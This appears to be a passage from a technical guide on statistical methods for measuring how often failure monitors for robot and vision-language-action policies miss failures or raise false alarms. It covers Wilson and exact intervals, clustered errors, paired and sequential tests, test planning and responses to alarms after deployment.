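*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Farid, Veer and colleagues, describes a method that seems to bound misses without any recorded failures. The method monitors the model that a self-driving car uses to predict other road users' movements. The car samples M possible futures from the model and calculates a cost for each, which is higher when the car is less safe. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as all but n of the sampled costs. The paper defines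 a failure as an actual cost in the top share p of the model's predicted costs, so the error rates follow from the binomial distribution alone.

With M = 100, p = 5 percent and n = 9, the miss rate is guaranteed to be at most 2.8 percent, but the false-alarm rate is only guaranteed to be at most 97.2 percent. The two limits always add up to 100 percent. The researchers attribute this to their analysis and report that both error rates were low in their driving tests. The definition of a failure is a larger problem. A crash doesn't count as a failure if the model had already predicted that it was likely, or if it was caused by something the cost function leaves out. An engineer still has to record some crashes to bound the share that go unflagged.

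## Estimating a missed-risk rate from a limited number of trials

The missed-risk rate is the share of failures that the monitor misses, so its precision depends on the number of failures in a test, not the total number of rollouts. In the invented log from the Square task, the monitor missed 6 of 40 failures in 200 rollouts. The 160 successes help estimate the false-alarm rate but not the missed-risk rate. Anglin (2026) makes the same point about text classifiers in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The sample size for recall, the share of true cases that a classifier finds, is the number of true cases, not the number of labelled texts.

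### The standard error and where it breaks

Suppose the n failures in a test are independent and the monitor has the same chance of missing each one. Failures that share a cause, such as one badly placed object, carry less information than this. With independent failures, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the *standard error* of the observed miss rate M is

SE = √[M(1 − M)/n].

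For the log, the standard error (SE) is √(0.15 × 0.85/40) = 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. Using all 200 rollouts as n would wrongly give 2.5 points. The usual 95 percent interval, M ± 1.96 SE, runs from 4 to 26 percent here.

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to testing language models, recommends calculating standard errors this way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reply that the approximation is poor with fewer than a few hundred results. In their simulations with 100 results, the 95 percent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to robot tests, few of which contain even 100 failures.

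The formula does worst when misses are rare. If a monitor misses none of 20 failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the monitor were certain never to miss. If it misses one, the 95 percent interval runs from −5 to 15 percent, although a miss rate can't be negative. Suppose the true miss rate is 5 percent. A test with 20 failures then has a 36 percent chance of containing no misses, in which case the interval contains only zero. Overall, only 64 percent of these "95 percent" intervals would contain the true rate. Anglin found coverage this low in some simulations with fewer than 50 cases and a classifier that rarely made mistakes.

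### Wilson and exact intervals

The *Wilson interval* fixes this by calculating the standard error at each possible true rate p instead of at the observed rate. It contains every p for which

|M − p| ≤ z√[p(1 − p)/n],

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Solving for p gives the two limits:

[M + z²/(2n) ± z√(M(1 − M)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

The interval's midpoint is roughly the miss rate the engineer would calculate after adding two misses and two detections to the data. The interval therefore keeps a sensible width even when the monitor missed nothing, and it never extends below zero.

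The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. If the monitor missed k of n failures, the upper limit is the true rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 2.5 percent. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more misses would have that probability. Whatever the true rate, at least 95 percent of such intervals contain it. The actual share is usually higher, so the interval is wider on average than it needs to be.

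| Misses | Observed rate | M ± 1.96 SE | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0 to 0% | 0 to 16.1% | 0 to 16.8% |
| 3 of 11 | 27.3% | 1.0 to 53.6% | 9.7 to 56.6% | 6.0 to 61.0% |
| 6 of 40 | 15.0% | 3.9 to 26.1% | 7.1 to 29.1% | 5.7 to 29.8% |
| 14 of 320 | 4.4% | 2.1 to 6.6% | 2.6 to 7.2% | 2.4 to 7.2% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is too cautious, and the Wilson interval is a good default for summarising a test. The exact interval is safer for claiming that the miss rate is below some limit. For 3 misses in 11 trials, the Wilson interval ends just below 57 percent. If the true miss rate were 57 percent, 11 trials would still produce three or fewer misses almost 5 percent of the time, nearly twice the 2.5 percent that the upper end of a 95 percent interval should allow.

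In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest(3, 11).proportion_ci(0.95, "exact")` returns the exact interval, and replacing `"exact"` with `"wilson"` returns the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues' printed example reverses the two `proportion_ci` arguments, which causes an error.

### A monitor that caught 8 of 11 failures

The second row of the table comes from a test on a physical robot. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a monitor for the VLA π0.5 and other policies. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a policy's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The robot had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. It failed in 11 of 19 attempts, always at the lid step.

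The best version of the monitor raised an alarm in 8 of the 11 failures, so it missed 27 percent. With so few failures, the results are compatible with a true miss rate from 6 to 61 percent (exact confidence interval). The same version raised a false alarm in one of the eight successes, or 12.5 percent, with an exact interval from 0.3 to 53 percent.

Even these wide intervals leave out some of the uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues specified every version of the monitor before fitting any of them, but they identified the best one from its results on the same 19 attempts. The best of several noisy results is often partly due to luck. The best version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the main version. The interval for the main version ran from 0.44 to 0.95, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance.

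The 27 percent miss rate also depends on counting late alarms as detections. The operator stopped a failing robot about two seconds after the failure began, and the median alarm came about two seconds before the stop, so perhaps half of the eight alarms came after the failure began. If four did, counting them as misses would raise the miss rate to 7/11, or 64 percent.

### When the monitor misses nothing

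A test with no misses still leaves room for a substantial miss rate. The previous section used the chance of no misses in n failures, (1 − M)ⁿ, to find how many failures an engineer needs to certify a given miss rate M. For a finished test, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

M = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 failures, the limit is 13.9 percent. A single miss among the 20 would raise it to 21.6 percent.

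These are one-sided limits, which place the whole 5 percent risk of error on the upper side. They suit a claim that the miss rate is at most some value, because the claim still holds if the true rate is lower. The two-sided interval in the table allows only 2.5 percent on the upper side, so its upper limit is higher, at 16.8 percent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the corresponding lower limit on the success rate, 83.2 percent for a policy that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20. Both conventions are legitimate, but a test report has to state which one it uses.

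The *rule of three* gives the one-sided limit without a calculator. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − M is about −M when M is small, so the limit is approximately

M ≈ 3/n.

If a monitor misses none of 20 failures, the rule of three (3/n) puts the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate at 15 percent, slightly above the exact limit. With no misses in 60 failures the limit is about 5 percent, and with none in 300 it is about 1 percent. If the policy fails in 2 percent of rollouts, collecting 300 failures takes about 15,000 rollouts. A claim that a monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of failures therefore needs support from a test with roughly 300 failures.

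### Planning a test

An engineer who wants the 95 percent interval to extend h on either side of the estimate can rearrange the standard error:

n = 1.96² × M(1 − M)/h².

If the expected miss rate is 10 percent and the 95 percent confidence interval has a half-width h of 5 percentage points, the required number of failures n is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0025, or about 139. Anglin obtains 138 or 145 using intervals that are more reliable in small samples. If 20 percent of rollouts fail, collecting 140 failures takes about 700 rollouts. At two minutes for each rollout and reset, that is about 23 hours on one robot.

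The table uses the larger of Anglin's two sets of figures, which come from a simplified form of the Wilson interval. The last two columns show the number of failures needed for ±5 points divided by the failure prevalence.

| Expected miss rate | Failures for ±10 points | Failures for ±5 points | Failures for ±2.5 points | Rollouts for ±5, 20% fail | Rollouts for ±5, 2% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
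| 5% | 31 | 93 | 314 | 465 | 4,650 |
| 10% | 40 | 145 | 562 | 725 | 7,250 |
| 20% | 61 | 245 | 983 | 1,225 | 12,250 |
| 30% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 | 1,600 | 16,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many failures, so ±2.5 points is rarely practical on a physical robot. Planning for a higher miss rate than expected is wise. With 145 failures, the interval is about ±5 points if the monitor misses the expected 10 percent, but about ±7.5 points if it misses 30 percent.

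A test with enough episodes to measure a policy's success rate can still have too few failures to measure a monitor's miss rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about a single task. For a policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time, 100 episodes give an interval of about ±6 points on the success rate but contain only about 10 failures. If the monitor misses one of those 10, the Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from 2 to 40 percent, according to a table of intervals for 10 trials in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

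The number of failures varies by chance. If 20 percent of rollouts fail on average, 700 rollouts will usually contain between 119 and 161 failures. Instead of fixing the number of rollouts, the engineer can run the policy until it has failed 140 times. This doesn't bias the estimated miss rate as long as the engineer decides when to stop without using the alarms. Stopping as soon as the miss rate looks good would bias it.

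### Where the failures come from

Most teams cannot wait for a good policy to fail 140 times, so they produce failures with harder scenes, induced faults or simulation. Each of these methods changes the population of failures on which the miss rate is measured.

Ahmed and colleagues' π0.5 policy rarely failed in the LIBERO simulator, so they made the scenes harder by moving objects up to 12 or 13 cm and rotating them up to 45 degrees. The policy then failed in 120 of 400 attempts. MIND detected 99 percent of 77 held-out failures, which corresponds to one miss and an exact interval for the miss rate of 0.03 to 7.0 percent. This interval applies to failures caused by displaced objects. The miss rate could be quite different if the policy later fails mostly with objects in their usual places.

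Simulated rollouts are easy to collect, but the failed ones can differ from failures on a physical robot. In simulated tests of another VLA, OpenVLA, 64 to 66 percent of the frames in failed rollouts came after failure onset, because the simulator kept running to the time limit. On the physical robot, where the operator stepped in, the figure was 9 to 14 percent. Ahmed and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between their simulated and physical results. To test whether the small number of robot failures caused the gap, they retrained the OpenVLA monitors on equally few rollouts. The median area under the ROC curve stayed between 0.86 and 1.00, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the main version on the robot. The comparison involves different policies and tasks, but it supports their explanation. If a person will stop the real rollouts, simulated ones should therefore end when a person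 would have stopped the robot.

Including induced faults can shift an estimated miss rate by more than its confidence interval reflects. For their 320 mostly induced failures, Huang and colleagues report an interval equivalent to a miss rate of 2.6 to 7.2 percent, well below the 12 percent miss rate for natural failures alone. The interval accounts only for sampling error in drawing 320 failures from a population with the same mix. Adding thousands more failures in the same proportions would narrow the interval around 4 percent without moving the estimate closer to the rate for natural failures.

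### Reweighting by type of failure

If the engineer knows how often each type of failure occurs in deployment, it is possible to correct the mix:

M = w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_K M_K,

where M_k is the miss rate for type k and w_k is that type's share of the failures in deployment.

In Huang and colleagues' simulated task of placing a ring over a post, the test contained 20 failures of each of six types. The monitor missed 7 of the 20 misalignments between ring and post, none of the 20 insecure grasps, and 1 of the 80 failures of the four induced types. The pooled miss rate is 8/120, or 7 percent, but the rate in deployment depends on the mix of failures. If 60 percent are misalignments and 40 percent are insecure grasps, with none of the induced types, the miss rate is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 0 = 21 percent. If misalignments rise to 80 percent and insecure grasps make up the rest, it is 28 percent.

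The standard error of a reweighted rate is

SE = √[Σ w_k² M_k(1 − M_k)/n_k],

where n_k is the number of test failures of type k. With the 60/40 mix, this gives 6.4 points. But the insecure grasps contribute nothing to it because the monitor missed none of them, which is the same flaw as before. A Bayesian calculation of the kind Bowyer and colleagues recommend avoids the problem. For each type, the engineer draws a few thousand plausible miss rates from a Beta(misses + 1, detections + 1) distribution, combines them using the weights, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. For the 60/40 mix, the range is about 12 to 37 percent. Reweighting has tripled the estimate and also made it less precise, since the 80 induced failures no longer count.

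Estimating the weights also requires data. Huang and colleagues ran the ring policy 20 times without interference, and it failed five times, which is far too few failures to estimate the mix of failure types. An engineer can often get better weights from old recordings, since past failures can be classified without the monitor. If a failure type occurs in deployment but is absent from the test, the cautious assumption is that the monitor misses every failure of that type.

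Reweighting corrects only the proportions of the types. Huang and colleagues induced ring drops by commanding the gripper to open. If these drops are easier to detect than those where the ring slips out of a closed gripper, the measured miss rate for drops will be too low, whatever weight it gets.

A single type of failure can dominate the result even without induced faults. In Ahmed and colleagues' second physical task, the robot had to stack two cups inside a third. The best version of MIND for this task missed 6 of 14 failures, or 43 percent, with an exact interval from 18 to 71 percent. The monitor raised an alarm for all six failures on the second cup but missed all four on the first. If a small change made the robot fumble the first cup more often, the miss rate would rise sharply. All 14 failures also came from one arrangement of the objects, so the test did not measure how the monitor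 would perform with another.

### What an error bar means

A figure such as "15 ± 6 percent" is ambiguous unless the text explains the second number. The *standard deviation* measures how much individual results vary, and it doesn't shrink as the test gets larger. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the engineer repeated the whole evaluation, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of failures. A *confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. The log from the Square task gives a different number for each:

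| Meaning of ± | Miss rate in the log |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a single result (0 or 1) | 15 ± 36% |
| Standard error | 15 ± 5.6% |
| 95% interval from the standard error | 15 ± 11% |

The upper limit of the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of failures the monitor misses is 29 percent. Mistaking ±5.6 for a 95 percent interval would put that limit at 21 percent.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, notes that AutoEval, a system for testing robot policies automatically, describes ±10 percent as the natural variance of robot evaluations without giving the formula behind its intervals. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, ±10 percentage points could be the standard error from 25 trials or the 95 percent confidence interval from 96, so a reader can't tell how much evidence supports the figure. The survey also criticises RoboArena,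 which has compared policies over thousands of rollouts at seven institutions, for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

Error bars can measure different kinds of variation, even when labelled. Huang and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.6 percent with a Wilson interval from 92.8 to 97.4, and also 93.4 ± 2.4 percent, where ±2.4 is the standard deviation across four training runs. The Wilson interval describes how the rate might change if the same monitor, with the same threshold, were tested on new failures of the same mix. The standard deviation describes how much the rate changes when someone retrains the monitor and tests it on the same failures. The two ranges happen to be similar in width, but neither includes the other's source of variation.

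*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) advises researchers to state the number of evaluations as well as a percentage, because the same percentage can support very different conclusions. For a monitor, engineers should report the number of misses and the total number of failures, as in "3 of 11 failures missed (27 percent; exact 95 percent interval, 6 to 61 percent)". If they also list these counts by failure type and mark which failures were induced, readers can calculate their preferred interval and reweight the result for their own robot.

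## Combining results across tasks, seeds and repeated trials

The intervals in the previous section are calculated as if every failure were independent. In most evaluations, though, the failures come from a handful of tasks and one or two trained policies, and failures that share a task or policy tend to be similar. Intervals that don't account for this similarity can be less than half as wide as they should be.

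### What varies in an evaluation

| What varies | Why the miss rate changes | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | Some positions lead to failures that are harder to detect | Run the policy from newly drawn starts |
| The policy's sampling | The same start can end in success or in different failures | Repeat each start several times |
| Tasks | A monitor may detect drops but miss wrong objects | Add tasks |
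| Policy training | A retrained policy fails in different ways | Retrain the policy and collect new rollouts |
| Monitor training | A retrained network gives the same rollouts different scores | Retrain the monitor with other random seeds |
| Calibration rollouts | Different successes give a different threshold | Collect several calibration sets |
| Labellers | People disagree about outcomes and onsets | Have a second person label the same videos |

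An error bar reflects only what varied between the results it summarises. A Wilson interval reflects variation in start states, as well as in the policy's sampling, only if the engineer drew the start states at random. A standard deviation across monitor seeds reflects variation in calibration only if each seed draws its own calibration rollouts.

Repeated splits of one set of rollouts reuse the same data, so they are not independent experiments. Huang and colleagues measured detection on 320 failures, and sampling 320 independent failures already gives a standard error of 1.2 points. Across 500 splits of the same successful rollouts, their detection rate had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Dividing that by √500 gives 0.08 points, which measures only the uncertainty in the average over splits. Another 5,000 splits would reduce that uncertainty without adding information about detection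 on new failures. The 14 VLA-TuG runs have the same limitation.

The variances of independent sources of error add. If the choice of tasks contributes a standard error of 6.5 points and retraining the monitor with a different seed shifts its miss rate by a standard deviation of 3 points, the uncertainty about a newly trained monitor on new tasks is √(6.5² + 3²), or 7.2 points. Removing the seed variation would only reduce this to 6.5 points, so adding more tasks is a better use of effort.

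### Clustered standard errors

Suppose an engineer tests a monitor on 10 tasks with 20 failures each. The monitor misses 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 7 and 13 failures on the respective tasks, which is 30 of 200, or 15 percent. Treating the failures as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but 13 of the 30 misses come from one task.

The formula used earlier for neighbouring states also applies to failures from the same task. The correlation within tasks here is about 0.3, so the 200 failures are worth

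200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 30

independent ones, and the standard error rises to 6.5 points.

The engineer can also calculate this *clustered standard error* without estimating the correlation. If task k has n_k failures and m_k misses, there are K tasks and n failures in total, and M is the overall miss rate, then

SE = (1/n) √[ K/(K − 1) · Σ_k (m_k − n_k M)² ].

At a miss rate of 15 percent, we would expect 3 misses per task. The squared differences between the actual counts and 3 add up to 152, so the standard error is √(10/9 × 152)/200 = 0.065. With only ten tasks, a 95 percent interval should extend 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, which gives 0.3 to 30 percent.

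The *cluster bootstrap* reaches a similar answer by simulation and also works for measures without a simple formula, such as the area under a curve:

1. Draw 10 tasks at random from the 10, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the rollouts from each task drawn, twice if the task came up twice.
3. Calculate the miss rate.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

For this test, the interval runs from about 5 to 28 percent. Resampling single failures instead of tasks would reproduce the error the method is meant to fix. The bootstrap also tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few tasks, because it can only resample the tasks in the test.

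Collecting more failures on the same tasks soon adds little precision. If failures within a task have a correlation of 0.3, any number of failures from ten tasks gives no more information than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent failures. Spreading the same 200 failures over 40 tasks makes them equivalent to about 91 independent failures and cuts the standard error to 3.7 points.

All of this assumes that the engineer wants to know about new tasks. If the robot will only ever do these ten, their differences are facts about the job and not sampling error. The standard error then comes from the variation within each task:

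SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_k n_k M_k(1 − M_k) ],

where M_k is the miss rate on task k. This gives 2.1 points. The same data therefore support a fairly precise claim about these tasks and a very imprecise one about others.

### Pooling failures or averaging tasks

When tasks supply different numbers of failures, the engineer has to decide how much weight each task gets. Suppose a policy fails 90 times on one task and 10 times on another, and the monitor misses 9 of the 90 and 6 of the 10. Pooling the failures gives a miss rate of 15 percent. Averaging the two tasks' miss rates, 10 and 60 percent, gives 35 percent.

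An owner can use the pooled rate to estimate what share of failures will go unflagged if the robot does these tasks, and fails at them, in the same proportions as in the test. The average of the per-task rates suits a developer who wants to know how often the monitor misses failures on a task picked at random from the list. A monitor that works only on the task with the most failures can have a good pooled rate and a poor average.

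Averaging the miss rates of separate tasks is less precise than pooling, because a few failures on one task can count as much as many on another. For these two tasks, the standard error is 7.9 points for the average and 3.2 points for the pooled rate. A task with a single failure contributes either 0 or 100 percent, and a task with no failures has no miss rate and is left out of the average. Engineers should decide which rate is the main result before the test, and publish the counts for each task so that readers can calculate the other.

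### Comparing two monitors on the same rollouts

Monitors that only record alarms can score the same rollouts, which makes comparisons between them much more sensitive. Suppose monitor A misses 20 of 200 failures and monitor B misses 30.

| | B detects | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A detects** | 165 | 15 |
| **A misses** | 5 | 15 |

The 180 failures on which the monitors agree reveal nothing about which is better. If the monitors were equally good, each of the other 20 would be as likely to be A's miss as B's, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 is

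p = 2 × P(Bin(20, 0.5) ≤ 5) = 0.041.

This is the exact version of McNemar's test, and `binomtest(5, 20).pvalue` calculates it in SciPy. An ordinary test for two proportions treats the results as coming from 400 separate failures and gives p = 0.13, so an engineer using it would probably conclude that the data show no difference.

Monitor A's advantage could still come from a lower threshold, so the engineer should make the same comparison on the successful rollouts, counting those in which only one monitor raised a false alarm.

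The coin-toss argument again assumes that failures are independent. To draw a conclusion about new tasks, the engineer can subtract A's misses from B's on each task, then add up the differences under every possible combination of plus and minus signs. Ten tasks give 1,024 combinations, and p is the share whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. If all ten of B's extra misses come from one task and the monitors tie on the others, p is 1, no matter how small the p-value from McNemar's test is.

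### Many monitors and many thresholds

If ten monitors are no better than a baseline, and the engineer tests each on separate rollouts at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one appears different is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. The p-value of 0.041 above is significant only if A against B was the only comparison, because with two the threshold would be 0.025.

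Comparing every pair of monitors makes the correction especially strict. Comparing the nine scores in FAIL-Detect, for example, would involve 36 pairs, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0014. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks robot policies, notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of policies, so the correction can hide real differences. An engineer with one new monitor should name the strongest baseline in advance and test only against that.

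When the engineer picks the monitor that missed the fewest failures, its measured miss rate will also tend to be lower than its true rate. Suppose ten monitors each have a true miss rate of 15 percent, and the engineer tests them on 40 failures. If their misses are independent, the lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 7 percent on average. Monitors scored on the same rollouts usually miss some of the same failures, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

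Tuning a threshold on the test set has a similar effect. An engineer could lower the threshold until the monitor just catches all 40 failures and report a miss rate of zero. By the ranking argument, the monitor would miss a new failure 1 time in 41, or 2.4 percent. That bias is small, but it grows when the engineer also picks the score, the window length and the type of threshold from the same results.

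Using separate rollouts for these choices solves the problem. Liu and colleagues used validation rollouts to choose among six types of threshold, other successful rollouts to set its value, and a third set for testing. When rollouts are too scarce for this, the engineer can hold out one task at a time, make every choice using the remaining tasks, and score only the held-out task.

### Stopping a test early

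Robot trials are slow, so evaluators are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once a difference looks significant. Running an ordinary test at the 5 percent level at five evenly spaced points raises the risk of a false positive to about 14 percent. Adding trials after a disappointing result causes the same problem.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a test that lets an evaluator compare two policies after every trial. The evaluator first fixes a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion. With a maximum of 50 trials per policy and a 5 percent risk, STEP adds 0.1 percentage points to its risk budget at each trial. For every possible pair of success counts, it calculates the probability of that pair if the policies were equally good. It then picks as many pairs as the accumulated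 budget allows to serve as stopping points, starting in effect with those that equally good policies would rarely produce.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum trials per policy | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towel folding, short and long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Spill cleaning, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, two VLAs | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
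| Stacking cubes in simulation, two policies | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The allowed risk was 1 percent for the cubes and 5 percent for the others. Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 trials in the towel test delayed the decision only from 19 to 23 trials, so a high maximum adds few trials when the difference is large. The carrot result is a reason for caution, since papers often present 8-point gaps between monitors as clear improvements.

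STEP assumes that each trial's starting state is drawn independently at random. In the towel test, however, Snyder and colleagues chose five starting states and ran each policy ten times from each. If results from the same starting state have a correlation of 0.3, a policy's 50 trials give about as much information about new starting states as 14 independent trials would. The conclusion is therefore better supported for those five starting states than for towels in general.

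STEP compares separate trials of two policies, so using it on monitors that share rollouts would ignore the pairing between their results. A simple sequential test for monitors A and B uses only the failures that one catches and the other misses. The engineer starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only B misses a failure and by 0.5 when only A does, and declares A better if the value reaches 20. If the monitors are equally good, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the value does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the engineer checks.

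The engineer could stop after eight misses by B alone and none by A alone. With 15 by B alone and 5 by A alone, the value is 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7, so the engineer would have to continue unless the value had reached 20 earlier. The fixed test gave p = 0.041 on the same data. This test requires stronger evidence because it allows the engineer to stop at any time.

Detection times should be analysed with a statistical test that handles graded results. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops sequential tests that do this for robot policies, and reports that they reduce the number of trials by up to 50 percent on hardware and 70 percent in simulation.

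### Error bars in three recent papers

Liu and colleagues report means and standard deviations over three seeds for ReAP and the methods it is compared with. STAC and ACCEL score the policy's own action generation, so their error bars are ±0.000 in every setting. These zeros show only that rerunning either method on the same rollouts gives the same result.

On LIBERO-10 with the VLA π0, ReAP's time-weighted accuracy was 0.780 ± 0.008, compared with 0.758 ± 0.005 for SAFE-MLP. The policy's reported success rate implies about 29 failures among the 150 test rollouts. Detecting one more failure at its first step would raise time-weighted accuracy by 1.7 points, so ReAP's 2.2-point lead is only slightly larger than the effect of one such detection. ReAP also led in the other three simulated settings, and this consistency is better evidence of an advantage than the margin in any one setting.

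The physical tests have no error bars. Each task had 40 test rollouts, and on the plate-stacking task ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.900 against 0.893 for logpZO. A single false alarm would change balanced accuracy by more than this 0.007 difference. But Liu and colleagues scored all the monitors on the same recordings, so publishing the alarms for each rollout would let readers run a paired test.

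Running many seeds can also make weak evidence look overwhelming. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) trains and calibrates SAFE's probe with extra rollouts that contain distracting objects and reworded instructions. It compares 30 seeds of each version using paired t-tests, corrected for 12 comparisons. For π0 in simulation, changing only the calibration data raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.33 to 0.44, with p below 10⁻¹⁰.

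The seeds evidently change the probe and its calibration, while the test rollouts stay the same (2,406 per policy in simulation). The p-value therefore shows only that the gain is consistent across seeds on those rollouts. Suppose one monitor is 2 points better on a test set by luck, and the difference has a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. Thirty seeds would give a p-value of about 0.001, and 300 seeds would give one below 10⁻²⁰, even though the gain is still due to luck. Resampling the test rollouts, grouped by task, would show how much of the gain is likely to carry over beyond this test set.

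Their area also covers only the false-alarm rates that their thresholds reached, so a monitor that always raises an alarm gets 0 instead of the usual 0.5. New calibration data can therefore increase the area just by spreading the thresholds over a wider range of false-alarm rates. Some of the gain from 0.33 to 0.44 may have come from this, since the probe itself was the same.

Ahmed and colleagues report bootstrap intervals over rollouts for MIND, which is better practice than using seeds alone. In simulation with π0.5, they write that MIND caught 99 percent of failures, compared with 95 percent for a monitor that uses all of the policy's activations, with half the false alarms. With 77 failures and 88 successes, that is 1 miss against 4 and 3 false alarms against 5. The lowest possible p from an exact paired test on the misses is 0.25, which occurs if the other monitor also missed MIND's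 one failure, so that the two differ on only three failures. For false alarms, the lowest possible p is 0.5. They describe the areas under the ROC curve as tied, which fits the evidence better.

On the physical robot, the version of MIND that averaged several scores did best on the stove task, but the version with a separate monitor for each group of inputs did best on the cup task. An engineer who had to pick one version before seeing either task should expect worse results than those of the best version on each task.

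### A reporting checklist

- Give the number of misses and failures, and of false alarms and successes, for every task.
- State what each ± means, what changed between the results behind it, and what stayed fixed.
- List the numbers of tasks, start states, trained policies, monitor seeds, calibration sets and labellers.
- Cluster the standard error by task if the claim extends to new tasks, and by start state if it extends to new starts.
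- Say whether the main rate pools failures or averages tasks.
- For two monitors on the same rollouts, report how many failures each missed alone, and do the same for false alarms.
- Count every monitor, threshold and window length tried, and name the data used to choose among them.
- Give the planned number of trials and the stopping rule.
- Publish a file with one row per rollout, containing its task, start, outcome, length and failure onset, and the time of each monitor's first alarm.

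## Running the monitor after deployment

After deployment, a monitor's alarms trigger responses that change what the robot does. Each alarm has to come early enough for the response to work. Once the robot responds, nobody can observe how the rollout would have ended without the response, so the monitor's errors are harder to count than in a test.

### Responses and the warning time they need

| Response | Warning time needed | What can go wrong |
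|---|---|---|
| Stop | Long enough to brake | The robot is pouring, carrying or supporting something |
| Hand over to a person | Long enough for the person to notice, understand the scene and take control | The person is busy |
| Return to an earlier state | Often none, if the robot can repeat the step after failing | The objects have moved, or something blocks the way back |
| Switch to a backup controller | Long enough to steer away from the failure | The backup controller fails too |

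The same monitor can therefore have a different miss rate for each response. Suppose an arm takes 0.3 seconds to brake and a person takes 5 seconds to take over. In the log from the Square task, 26 of the 40 failures might have an alarm at least 0.3 seconds before it is too late to prevent the failure, but only 9 might have one at least 5 seconds before. The monitor then misses 35 percent of failures if the robot stops and 78 percent if it calls a person. If the alarm times come from recordings, the engineer also has to allow for the time it takes to compute the score.

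Stopping is safe only if the robot can hold still without doing harm. A drone can't cut its motors in midair, so Feldman and colleagues suggest that it hover, which still requires a working controller. If an arm freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. Because a false alarm can come at any time, engineers should trigger stops at every stage of some successful rollouts and see what happens. Where freezing is unsafe, the robot should instead make a short movement, such as turning the cup upright.

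Calling an operator works only if few robots need help at once. If ten robots each raise two alarms an hour and each alarm takes three minutes to handle, the operator has no free time. Even with half as many alarms, about half of them would come while the operator was busy with another. An intervention budget like ThriftyDAgger's can limit this load.

### Returning to an earlier state

Rewind-IL, the system by Zheng and colleagues, moves the arm back to a point from which the policy can try again. Before deployment, a vision-language model identifies moments in the demonstration videos when part of the task is complete, such as just after a grasp. For each moment, the system stores the policy's embedding of a typical example as a checkpoint.

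During a rollout, the software compares the current embedding with these checkpoints. When the similarity to the closest one has not risen for about a second, the software sets that checkpoint as the return point. After an alarm, the arm moves straight back to the joint position it had when the similarity was highest. The policy discards its old plan and starts again from there.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on six tasks with a two-armed robot, using 20 rollouts per task for each method. In the disturbed rollouts, an operator interfered until part of the task visibly failed, for example by reopening a drawer the robot had closed.

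| Failure detector | Where the arm returns | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No return | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind-IL's score | Checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect | Checkpoint | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| Rewind-IL's score | Back until the score is normal | 66.7% | 20.8% |

Without disturbances, Rewind-IL succeeded in 16 more of 120 rollouts than the policy alone, with a small gain of one to four rollouts on each of the six tasks. The gain was larger under disturbance, but every rollout in that test went wrong at least once, so the result shows how well the robot recovers, not how much a typical deployment would improve.

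Where the arm returned to mattered more than which detector was used. Moving the arm back only until the score was normal gave almost no benefit. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the arm stopping on the same path that had led to the failure.

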